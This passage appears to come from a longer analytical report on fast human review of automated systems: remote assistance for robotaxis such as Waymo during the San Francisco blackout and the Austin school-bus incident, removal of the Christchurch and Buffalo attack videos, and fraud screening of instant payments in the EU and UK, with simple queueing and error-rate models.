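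Markey's office correctly objects that the delay is two-thirds higher for the overseas agents. But moving them all to the United States would save only a fifth of a second per question, much less time than anyone needs to understand an unfamiliar street. A more serious problem is that Waymo gives only an average, and a car stuck at a junction is likely to be one of the slow cases.

Other companies gave Markey similar figures, all of them for the network alone:

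| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Location of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | Michigan |
| Waymo, American agents | 150 ms | – | Arizona and Michigan |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | United States |
| Waymo, overseas agents | 250 ms | – | Philippines |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – | Nevada |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | United States |
| Aurora | – | – | Texas and Pennsylvania |
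| Tesla | – | – | Texas and California |

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said that disclosing it would reveal little anyway, because the software resolves the vast majority of questions before an agent answers. Asking early hides much of the delay, since the software keeps working while the agent responds. VizWiz similarly began recruiting workers while the user was still taking a photograph. Asking early also uses up agents' time on questions that turn out not to need an answer.

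Waymo's other figures imply an upper limit on how much help its cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week, during which the cars complete 400,000 trips. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of only 1.8 minutes on each trip, or about 11 seconds per mile. The cars must therefore do most of their driving without help. However, if each question takes an agent 15 seconds, the agents could still answer about seven questions per trip.

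Waymo has about 43 cars for every agent, so it relies on few cars needing help at once. The companies' usual safe fallback is for the vehicle to pull over. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe even if nobody responds, for example by leaving the freeway. Markey's office points out that this assumes a vehicle can find a safe place to stop without advice. Zoox also monitors how busy its agents are and offers fewer robotaxis when the agents are overloaded, according to its letter.

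### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced these checks early on as a precaution and that they had worked in smaller outages.

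Waymo at first refused to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the number and a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some traffic lights go dark, and the cars cross without notable problems |
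| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the recall of its cars |
| Next day | The service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The commission defines such a stop as one in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says the total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

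People had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals in its summary of a public hearing in March 2026. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (The summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must refer to stops, since only 829 cars were there.)

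Emergency workers who tried to reach Waymo also had to wait. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the hearing that her staff had called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The mayor reached Waymo's executives almost immediately by contacting them directly. The blackout had overloaded the staff who answered requests from cars and the staff who answered calls from firefighters at the same time.

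Waiting at a junction is a reasonable fallback for a single car, because other traffic can usually get around it, but it works much less well when many cars do it together. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software had not failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo replied at the hearing that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. This explains why it let existing trips finish, but it is a weaker reason for accepting new ones for almost an hour after the answers had slowed.

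### Why the answers slowed so suddenly

Koopman's criticism is easier to assess with a model of the queue. The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but on that evening one fire was prompting hundreds of cars to ask the same question. The formula also puts no limit on the number of requests, whereas a car waiting at one junction cannot yet ask about the next. For a fixed group of cars that send questions faster than agents can answer them, the average time to an answer settles at

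$$W=\frac{N}{C}-Z$$

where N is the number of cars in the dark area, C is the number of answers that agents can give per minute, and Z is the average number of minutes a car drives between receiving one answer and asking the next question. Each car drives for Z minutes and waits for W, so together the cars ask N/(Z + W) questions a minute. The wait grows until that rate has fallen to C.

Waymo has not published the inputs, so these are assumptions. Suppose 420 cars, about half of the 829, are in the area at once. Seven of the 70 agents are free to help them while the others handle the rest of the fleet, and each answer takes 15 seconds of work. The seven agents can then give 28 answers a minute. The first row of the table uses Erlang C because the agents can still keep up, and the other two rows use the formula above.

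| Driving time between questions | Average time to an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 18 seconds | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 140 |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 280 |

If each car requests help every ten minutes instead of every twenty, perhaps because more traffic lights are out or the traffic is more confusing, the time to an answer rises from 18 seconds to five minutes. Most of that queue would build up within half an hour. This could explain why the cars kept driving all afternoon and then stalled in large numbers at around five o'clock.

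With ten minutes between questions, the model produces roughly 1,400 waits of over two minutes in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended the service. That is close to the actual count of 1,593, but that count covers eleven hours and includes other kinds of stop. Different assumptions could also produce a similar number, so the match does not show that the model's assumptions are right.

In the model, Waymo could cut the wait back to seconds by assigning seven more agents, withdrawing half the cars or halving the number of questions. Withdrawing cars works best before the queue forms, because a car returning to the depot may have to cross more dark junctions. Extra agents help only if they have already passed the test for this type of question.

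Waymo focused on reducing the number of questions its cars ask remote agents. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there the context that an agent would otherwise have to supply. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also set up an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic signals, gave its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems. It would not tell the city when it would have more staff.

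One decision for a whole region can replace hundreds of separate answers because nearly all of them would have been the same. The exceptions include junctions where police are directing traffic, as they did at some of San Francisco's dark intersections. A car that no longer asks for confirmation has to recognise an officer's signals by itself. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because they had trouble at intersections where a person was directing traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*.

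California has since set response-time limits. In April, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The longest hold in December was more than a hundred times that long. Local officials can also order robotaxis out of an emergency area, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports a two-minute limit. If agents are minutes behind, as they were in the blackout, the cars will have to obey such an order without individual advice.

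### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, which meant that traffic in both directions had to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened from video. According to its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three other vehicles then passed the bus.

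The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" after a fourth vehicle had gone by. The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

The car had correctly stopped, but a person's answer led it to proceed when it should have waited. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or had seen outdated images because of a slow connection. Both explanations seem unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and the bus kept its stop arms out the whole time, so an image a fraction of a second old would have shown the same scene. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

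The incident also exposed a weakness in the car's ability to reject advice. The car had requested help because its software could not interpret the signals with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's answer. A car can more easily reject a suggested path that a cyclist is blocking, because its sensors can detect the cyclist. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) uses the incident to dispute the industry's claim that the computer rejects bad advice.

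A faster answer would have gained very little, because the car was empty and the bus would have moved on once the children were aboard. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake. For a question like this one, Waymo could also require a second agent to agree before the car moves. This would delay traffic by a few seconds, which is minor when a wrong "No" could kill a child.

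In another Austin incident seven weeks later, a Waymo attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting stopped across the road and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated system and drive the car away. Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes, and the ambulance found another route. Waymo's staff could talk to the officer but could not drive the car, so advice alone could not have moved it. Tesla justifies its limited remote driving as a way to move a car promptly in such situations.

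### Waymo in late 2026

In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could make its cars pass a stopped school bus after first slowing or stopping, and said it had already updated every affected car by 17 November. The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since found that most of the incidents it identified happened after that date. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out why, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The causes could include wrong answers from remote agents as well as software faults.

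Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for part of that time and, as Koopman notes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, many buses have no cameras to record violations. Koopman also complains that Waymo had twice promised a fix. Waymo's broader defence is that, by its own count, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. That record can be accurate even if the cars handle certain rare situations badly.

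Remote agents have much less time to reply on freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, and that the company then paused freeway rides in every city. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it could be well inside a closed lane before an agent replied. Stopping in a fast lane to wait for the answer would also be dangerous.

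Remote assistance also depends on the software detecting when it needs help. Hogan describes a Waymo that tried to pass a police car weaving across a freeway to hold back traffic. A human driver who had never seen this manoeuvre would probably slow down and follow the police car. Koopman's first condition for safe remote assistance is that the software detects an unusual situation and reduces the risk before calling anyone. If the software wrongly classifies the situation with high confidence, it doesn't request help, so having more agents available makes no difference.

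Waymo now operates in 15 metropolitan areas, and InsideEVs reports that the company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of 43 cars per agent, it would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car because its software needs help less often per mile as it improves. If the rate fell by 85%, the present 70 agents could handle 20,000 cars on an ordinary day. But if something went wrong everywhere at once, each agent would have about 286 cars to deal with. Better software can therefore leave Waymo more exposed to a sudden surge if it hires only for normal demand.

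## Removing live video: the Christchurch attack

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook had about 15,000 people reviewing content and prioritized reports about live video, but it removed the video only after the broadcast had ended and the police had contacted the company. Over the next day, people tried to upload about 1.5 million copies. This surge had a single cause, like the one that overwhelmed Waymo's agents during the San Francisco blackout.

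### The broadcast

New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry established the times of the attack. The government barred the inquiry from examining media platforms, so the main source on what happened inside Facebook is the company's own posts. The most detailed is *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) by Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president. The last three times in this table are less exact than the others.

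| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.28 pm | The attacker links to his Facebook page on 8chan, a discussion board |
| 1.33 pm | The broadcast begins |
| 1.40 pm | The shooting begins |
| 1.41 pm | The police receive the first emergency call |
| 1.51 pm | The broadcast ends, after about 17 minutes |
| About 2 pm | The police arrest the attacker |
| About 2.02 pm | A Facebook user reports the video for the first time |
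| Not published | The police contact Facebook, which removes the video within minutes |

The video had fewer than 200 views during the broadcast and about 4,000 by the time Facebook removed it, so roughly 95% of the views came after the broadcast. A faster response to the first report could have prevented some of these later views, but it could not have helped the police find the attacker, whom they had already arrested.

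Facebook relied on viewers to report the video, but the attacker had recruited some of them from a message board whose users he expected to help spread it. Facebook accelerated reports about videos that were still live, but it accelerated reports about broadcasts that had just ended only if they mentioned suicide. The first report arrived 12 minutes after the broadcast ended and gave a different reason, so it went through another procedure.

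Facebook said that nobody reported the video while it was live, but Jared Holt, a journalist at Right Wing Watch, told Business Insider that he had reported it during the attack. If he is right, Facebook received a warning in time and failed to act on it. Facebook has not published the records that could show whether he did.

Software did not detect the broadcast either. According to Rosen, a detection system needs thousands of examples of the content it is meant to detect, and Facebook had very few videos like this one. He added that a system sensitive enough to detect the attack might also flag thousands of violent video game streams, and reviewers could then miss the real attack among them.

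Some people suggested delaying every broadcast, as television stations do. A television delay works because a producer is watching the channel and can cut the feed. Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day. If there were two million, averaging 15 minutes each, watching them all would take 500,000 hours a day, or more than 60,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Rosen's other objection, that a delay would slow users' reports, is weaker, because a 30-second delay would have made little difference to a report that took 29 minutes.

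Newshub's *Christchurch mosque attacks* (2023) reports that police headquarters watched the old footage after the arrest and believed it was live. An inquest heard that this contributed to a delay in taking patients to hospital. The attacker had also falsely told the arresting officers that there were other gunmen.

### The copies

*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours. Software blocked more than 1.2 million of these during upload. The other 300,000 or so appeared on the site before Facebook removed them.

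YouTube had fewer copies but less success in blocking them. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said in KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019) that at times a new copy arrived about every second. Normally, software flagged a suspicious video and a reviewer watched it before YouTube decided whether to remove it. A few hours into the crisis, YouTube began removing everything its software identified as violent footage of the attack, without waiting for a reviewer. It also switched off search for recent uploads.

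The copies alone should not have overwhelmed YouTube's reviewers, although Mohan blamed the volume of uploads. If each copy took a reviewer one minute, an upload every second would keep 60 people busy, and Google had announced that it would hire up to 10,000 moderators. Reviewers also had to judge news reports and commentary that the software flagged, but Mohan did not say how many. Delay was probably the bigger problem, because each copy stayed online while it waited for review, and anyone who saw it could copy it again.

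A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that each copy on a site leads to r new uploads per hour, that another s copies per hour arrive from elsewhere, and that the site removes a copy after T hours on average. If rT is less than 1, the number of copies online settles at

$$n=\frac{sT}{1-rT}$$

In an invented example, 100 copies of a video reach a site from elsewhere each hour, and each copy online leads to two more per hour. If the site removes each copy after six minutes, about 13 will be online at any moment. If removal takes 24 minutes, 200 will be online, and at 30 minutes or more the number grows without limit. This pattern explains why a fairly small delay in review can leave many more copies online during a surge.

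YouTube had left flagged videos up until a person reviewed them, but with this change it began removing them immediately, and a person reviewed them only if the uploader appealed. This meant asynchronous review for news organisations, whose legitimate reports YouTube expected to remove by mistake. Mohan called the change a "trade-off" in The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*. The article reported that many harmless videos disappeared, but YouTube did not publish a number.

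Facebook made the decision easier to automate by changing its rule to ban all footage of the attack, including short clips in news reports and videos shared to condemn the violence. Software then only had to detect the footage, which is much simpler than judging why someone had posted it.

### Fingerprints and their limits

Both companies found copies using fingerprints, also called hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file. An exact hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it can find only identical files. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. One simple version works as follows:

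1. The software shrinks a frame of the video to a grid nine pixels wide and eight high, and removes the colour.
2. It compares each pixel with the one to its right and records a 1 if the first is brighter or a 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 digits.
3. It does the same for a new upload and counts how many digits differ.
4. If fewer than, say, ten differ, it treats the upload as a copy.

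Compressing or resizing a video hardly affects which parts are brighter, so the copy still matches. Filming a television with a phone changes the image much more, because the recording may include the edge of the screen, a reflection and part of the room. Raising the limit from ten differences to twenty would catch more of these copies but also more unrelated videos.

Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the Christchurch video. Some people had edited the video to avoid detection, while others had innocently filmed or recorded a screen showing it. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which could identify copies whose picture had changed too much for visual matching. YouTube's software could recognise half of the original video, but it had trouble with animated versions and with altered clips of two or three seconds.

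Fingerprinting applies a decision that someone has already made about a video to later copies of it. The 1.5 million uploads included about 800 versions, or nearly 1,900 uploads per version on average, so judging each version once saved a great deal of work. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* still found eight copies on Facebook a year later, although the company had by then removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack.

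Companies can avoid repeating each other's reviews by sharing fingerprints. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and Facebook added fingerprints of its 800 versions of the video to the group's database. Other members could then block versions that their reviewers had not seen. But if one company wrongly labels a news clip as terrorist material, several sites may remove it.

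No database contains footage of an attack that is happening for the first time, so recognising it requires either a person or a classifier, which is software that judges new material by its resemblance to past examples.

### Buffalo, three years later

On 14 May 2022, a gunman inspired by the Christchurch attack killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the shooting on Twitch, a streaming service owned by Amazon. *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the response.

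| | Christchurch, 2019 | Buffalo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of broadcast | about 17 minutes | under 25 minutes |
| Time live after the shooting began | about 11 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| How the broadcast ended | it stopped before Facebook acted | Twitch cut it off |
| Live views | fewer than 200 | 28 or fewer |

Twitch acted much faster than Facebook had, but the reason is unclear. Twitch uses automated detection, round-the-clock reviewers and urgent handling of user reports, and Ofcom does not say which of these caught the broadcast.

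The two-minute response also failed to stop the video from spreading. Somebody, probably one of the few viewers, recorded it, and millions of people later saw copies. GIFCT activated its emergency procedure about two hours after the attack, and over the next 25 hours its members added 130 videos and 740 images to the database. People got around this by posting links on large platforms to copies hosted on small sites outside the group. By 19 May, Tech Against Terrorism, which alerts such sites, had found 105 distinct copies of the video and the attacker's manifesto on 26 platforms.

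Ofcom doubts that the companies' response determined how far the footage spread. GIFCT used the same procedure that September, after a gunman in Memphis broadcast part of his attack on Facebook, and that footage spread much less. Ofcom attributes the difference to the ideology behind the Buffalo attack and to a small group of people who promoted the video. To prevent all copies, a platform would have to act before any viewer started recording, which is faster than any reviewer could manage.

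Platforms can reduce the risk before a broadcast starts by limiting who may stream. By 2022, YouTube required at least 50 subscribers before someone could stream from a phone. After Christchurch, Facebook introduced a "one strike" policy that restricts live broadcasting for people who break certain rules. Neither measure requires a reviewer to judge a live broadcast quickly, but an attacker with no previous violations could still stream under Facebook's policy.

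### What YouTube lost without reviewers

YouTube's emergency measure in 2019 was too brief to measure its downsides, but the company used a similar one for months during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, YouTube announced that many reviewers would stay at home and that software would remove some videos without a human check. It promised not to issue strikes, the penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, for these removals unless it was highly confident that the video broke the rules.

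YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains the choice the company faced when it had fewer reviewers. YouTube could remove only what reviewers had time to check and leave more harmful videos online, or it could remove more videos automatically and accept more mistakes. It chose to remove more automatically. Removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children more than tripled because YouTube accepted lower accuracy in those areas.

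| Period | Videos removed | Appeals | Reinstated | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| A more recent quarter | 9.5 million | 482,000 | 72,000 | 15% |

The 2019 figures come from Tubefilter (2020). The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the appeals for the first half of 2020, and the last row is from Google's *Appeals*. The first row is the least reliable because Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* says the company later corrected its counts of appeals and reinstatements for late 2019.

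The number of reinstated videos nearly quadrupled in spring 2020, but that number is only a minimum count of the mistakes. Fewer than 3% of uploaders appealed, and those who received no strike had less reason to. If the other removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube would have removed more than five million videos by mistake. That estimate is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

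The true number could still be large. By YouTube's account, reviewers in a normal quarter cleared millions of videos that software had flagged. Software was already finding most violations before the pandemic, and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) puts its share in spring 2020 at 95%. The reviewers' main contribution was therefore to prevent mistaken removals.

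The benefit of the extra removals is harder to measure. To estimate what share of views go to videos that break its rules, YouTube has people check a random sample. In late March and early April 2020, it had too few reviewers to check the full sample, so the evidence about the shortage's effects is weaker.

In September, Tubefilter (2020) reported that YouTube was bringing back more of its reviewers. The more recent appeal success rate of 15% suggests that removals have become more accurate, although people now appeal about 5% of removals and the mix of videos has changed.

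### Deadlines set by law

The European Union's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, gives a company one hour to remove or block an item after a national authority orders it to. India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to give platforms three hours, instead of 36, to obey a court or government order against many kinds of unlawful content.

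Critics argue that such short deadlines push companies to automate. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, objected that three hours leaves no time for meaningful human review. The problem is worst for small companies, because an order may arrive at night. Keeping one qualified person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four full-time employees, even if no orders come. A company that cannot afford this may obey every order without reading it, or filter uploads aggressively, hoping to receive fewer orders.

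The EU regulation partly answers this objection. Its one-hour limit begins only after an official has examined the material and issued an order, so the company does not have to find or classify anything within the hour. Authorities also cannot force a company to use automated tools, and they normally give a company 12 hours' notice before its first order. This is a reasonable answer on detection but a less convincing one on mistaken orders, because a company that doubts an order usually has to remove the material first and challenge the order later.

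Companies take much longer to respond to other official orders. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists 36 removal orders that YouTube received from European authorities in the first half of 2025, mostly about hate speech. YouTube took a median of 17 days to act on an order or decide not to. A lawyer who normally has weeks to decide whether an order is valid cannot do the same review in an hour.

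Neither deadline would have shortened the Christchurch broadcast, which lasted 17 minutes. Facebook removed the original video within minutes of hearing from the police, well inside both limits.

### Moderation in 2025 and 2026

According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, YouTube's software now automatically removes spam, copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected, and other material that it identifies as a violation with high confidence. Most other videos that it flags go to a reviewer. YouTube acts on a user's report only after a person has checked the video, and a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles any appeal.

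Official complaints from the public follow a similar split. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received about 742,000 legal notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, more than half of them about copyright and only 2,323 about violent extremism. Software processed 30% without human involvement, and the median time to act was under a day.

The volume is close to that of spring 2020. According to Google's *Transparency Center*, YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, or over ten million a quarter. In the recent quarter detailed in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, software first flagged 97% of removed videos. About 55% came down before anyone had watched them, and another 25% had ten views or fewer. But 1.3%, or about 120,000 videos, had more than 10,000 views.

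## Screening instant payments

Banks that screen payments for fraud have seconds or less to decide, whereas the legal deadlines for removing videos allow an hour or more. The two main kinds of fraud they look for are unauthorised payments, in which a criminal uses somebody else's card or account, and authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the criminal persuades the account holder to send the money, perhaps by posing as a builder, a romantic partner or the bank. Missing a fraud is expensive because the criminal can move the money on as soon as it arrives. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator, found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund.

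### A card payment and an instant transfer

A card payment in a shop typically goes as follows:

1. The customer taps the card. The terminal sends the details through the shop's bank and the card network to the customer's bank, which takes a few hundred milliseconds.
2. Software at the customer's bank checks the balance and gives the payment a fraud score, based on the customer's past spending and on known frauds. It has a fraction of a second.
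3. The answer travels back, and the terminal shows it within a second or two of the tap.
4. The shop's bank receives the money later, often the next day. The customer has weeks or months to dispute the payment.

For bank transfers in euros, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), known as the Instant Payments Regulation, sets the limit by law:

1. The payer enters a name and an account number. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match, and shows the payer the result. The ten-second limit has not started yet.
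2. The payer authorises the transfer. The ten seconds begin when the payer's bank receives the order, at any hour of any day.
3. The payer's bank checks that the money is there, sets it aside and immediately sends the payment on.
4. The payee's bank makes the money available and confirms this before the ten seconds are up.
5. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank immediately restores the payer's account to its earlier state.

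The last step is a safe fallback required by law, and it means a slow review has the same result as a refusal. Nobody loses money, although a payer trying to secure a flat may miss out on it.

### Why nobody reviews the ordinary payment

Human review of every transfer would fail the latency test even if an analyst were always free. If reviews took ten seconds on average, and their times varied as the Erlang C formula assumes, 37% would exceed the ten-second limit, which also has to cover the banks' messages to each other.

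The analyst would also learn little in that time. The screen could show the amount, the payee and the customer's history, but the software has already used all of these. In an APP scam, the missing evidence is what the criminal told the customer, and finding that out usually takes a phone call.

Many banks screened for sanctions by comparing both parties to every transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. The software flagged a very large number of payments, most of which turned out to be innocent when a person reviewed them. According to the EU regulation's preamble, banks could not complete these reviews within the time limit for instant payments, so they rejected the flagged payments.

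The regulation separated sanctions screening from individual payments. Banks now check their own customers against the asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and again as soon as new sanctions take effect. An employee can then investigate a doubtful match without delaying a payment. This works because sanctions apply to a person, whose status rarely changes between payments. Fraud screening can't be separated from the payment in this way, because an honest customer may be about to send money to a criminal.

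### Four possible decisions

Software approves nearly all payments and refuses some, such as those from a card that the owner has reported stolen. If a payment is doubtful, the bank can check with the customer or hold the payment for an analyst.

Asking the customer takes little time because the customer is already there and has only one case to deal with. It works well when a criminal has stolen a card number, since a text message asking whether the payment is genuine goes to the real owner. It works less well for an APP scam, because the criminal has deceived the person answering and may have told them what to say.

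Too many questions also drive honest customers away. Frontier Economics heard that some payments made through other companies' apps required customers to go through six to sixteen screens. One firm reported that the share of customers who completed such payments fell by about ten percentage points after a bank began requiring them to use a card reader the first time they paid a shop this way.

A hold gives an analyst time to call the customer, but the analyst often has to try to persuade the customer that the payment is a scam. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist teams had to work at "breaking the spell". Refusing the payment may not be enough, because a victim who trusts the criminal can send the money from another bank.

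### How many honest payments a hold catches

Fraud is so rare that even accurate software holds mostly honest payments. Let p be the share of payments that are fraudulent, r the share of frauds that the software holds, and f the share of honest payments that it holds by mistake. The number of honest payments held for each fraud held is then

$$\frac{f\,(1-p)}{r\,p}$$

Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day and one in 10,000, or 100 a day, is fraudulent. The true British rate is probably somewhat lower, since Frontier Economics counted about 34,700 scam payments a month among several billion transfers a year. Suppose also that an analyst spends 15 minutes on each held payment, including the call. The three settings in the table are invented to show how the results change as the bank lowers the fraud score at which it holds a payment.

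| Setting | Frauds held | Honest payments held | Honest payments per fraud | Analyst hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 30% of frauds, 0.02% of honest payments | 30 | 200 | 7 | 58 |
| Medium: 60% of frauds, 0.1% of honest payments | 60 | 1,000 | 17 | 265 |
| Broad: 80% of frauds, 0.5% of honest payments | 80 | 5,000 | 62 | 1,270 |

At the medium setting, the software correctly passes 99.9% of honest payments, yet about 94% of the payments it holds are honest. The ratio of honest payments to frauds among those held slightly understates how many honest payments the bank delays for each fraud it stops, because analysts may release some frauds by mistake. If they release one in five, the bank delays about 21 honest payments for each fraud it stops. If analysts are busy 80% of the time, the bank needs just over 40 of them on eight-hour shifts every day.

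Moving from the medium to the broad setting stops at most 20 more frauds and takes about 1,000 more hours, or 50 hours per fraud. At £20 an hour, preventing each fraud costs £1,000, while the average loss is a little over £900, based on British figures for 2025. A bank can improve on this by holding mainly large payments, but it would then let more small frauds through.

The medium setting holds about 0.11% of all payments, which is close to an official estimate. The British government's best estimate was that 0.12% of payments would raise a fraud alert, with a range of 0.04% to 0.24%, according to *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the government's cost estimates. A spreadsheet error in an earlier version put the number of alerts at 16 to 27 million, and the corrected range was 2.7 to 16.4 million. The correction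 accounted for most of the fall in the expected benefit to businesses from £33.1 million a year to £9.3 million.

### More time in the UK

British transfers usually arrive within seconds, but the law already allowed banks until the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects fraud by someone other than the payer has been able to wait until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the conditions. (The FCA, or Financial Conduct Authority, regulates British financial firms.)

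The law sets two deadlines. If a payment order arrives on a Friday and there is no public holiday, the bank has until the end of Monday to establish reasonable grounds for suspicion and tell the customer about the delay. It then has until the end of Thursday to decide whether to make the payment. Software can raise the first alert, but the FCA warns that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, and the grounds must be based on facts.

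The bank can use the delay only to contact the customer or others who may know more, such as the police or the payee's bank. It must release the payment as soon as it has established that the payment should go ahead, so it cannot make every doubtful payment wait four days. It also has to cover any interest or charges that the delay causes, such as a fee for paying a credit card bill late. It doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses an investment.

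Four days is enough time for a phone call, so only the capacity test still matters, and a bank can spread a busy Friday's cases over the following week. Several firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious after four days but had found no more evidence. The FCA replied that the delay had not changed the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment, so the bank still has to choose between making the payment and refusing it.

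Card payments that a shop initiates fall outside these rules. A four-day wait would be of little use to someone standing at a till.

### A name check in the EU

The EU kept the ten-second limit for instant payments but added a check before the payer authorises the transfer. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account. If the names almost match, the bank shows the payer the name on the account. If they don't match, it warns that the money may go to someone else. The payer can still go ahead. If a bank fails to do the check properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it has to refund the payer. Banks in EU countries outside the euro area have until July 2027 to introduce the check.

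The check takes the bank's software a moment, and the payer can think about the result for as long as they like. The payer can judge well whether "J. Smith" is their plumber, and the check also catches mistyped account numbers. It offers less protection if a criminal gives the account's true name and a plausible story to explain it, for example that the money has to pass through a solicitor.

British experience suggests that name checks leave large scam losses in place. The largest banking groups began introducing the checks in 2020, and they covered about 90% of transfers. Consumers still lost £460 million to authorised push payment (APP) scams in 2023.

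### What happened to losses and honest payments

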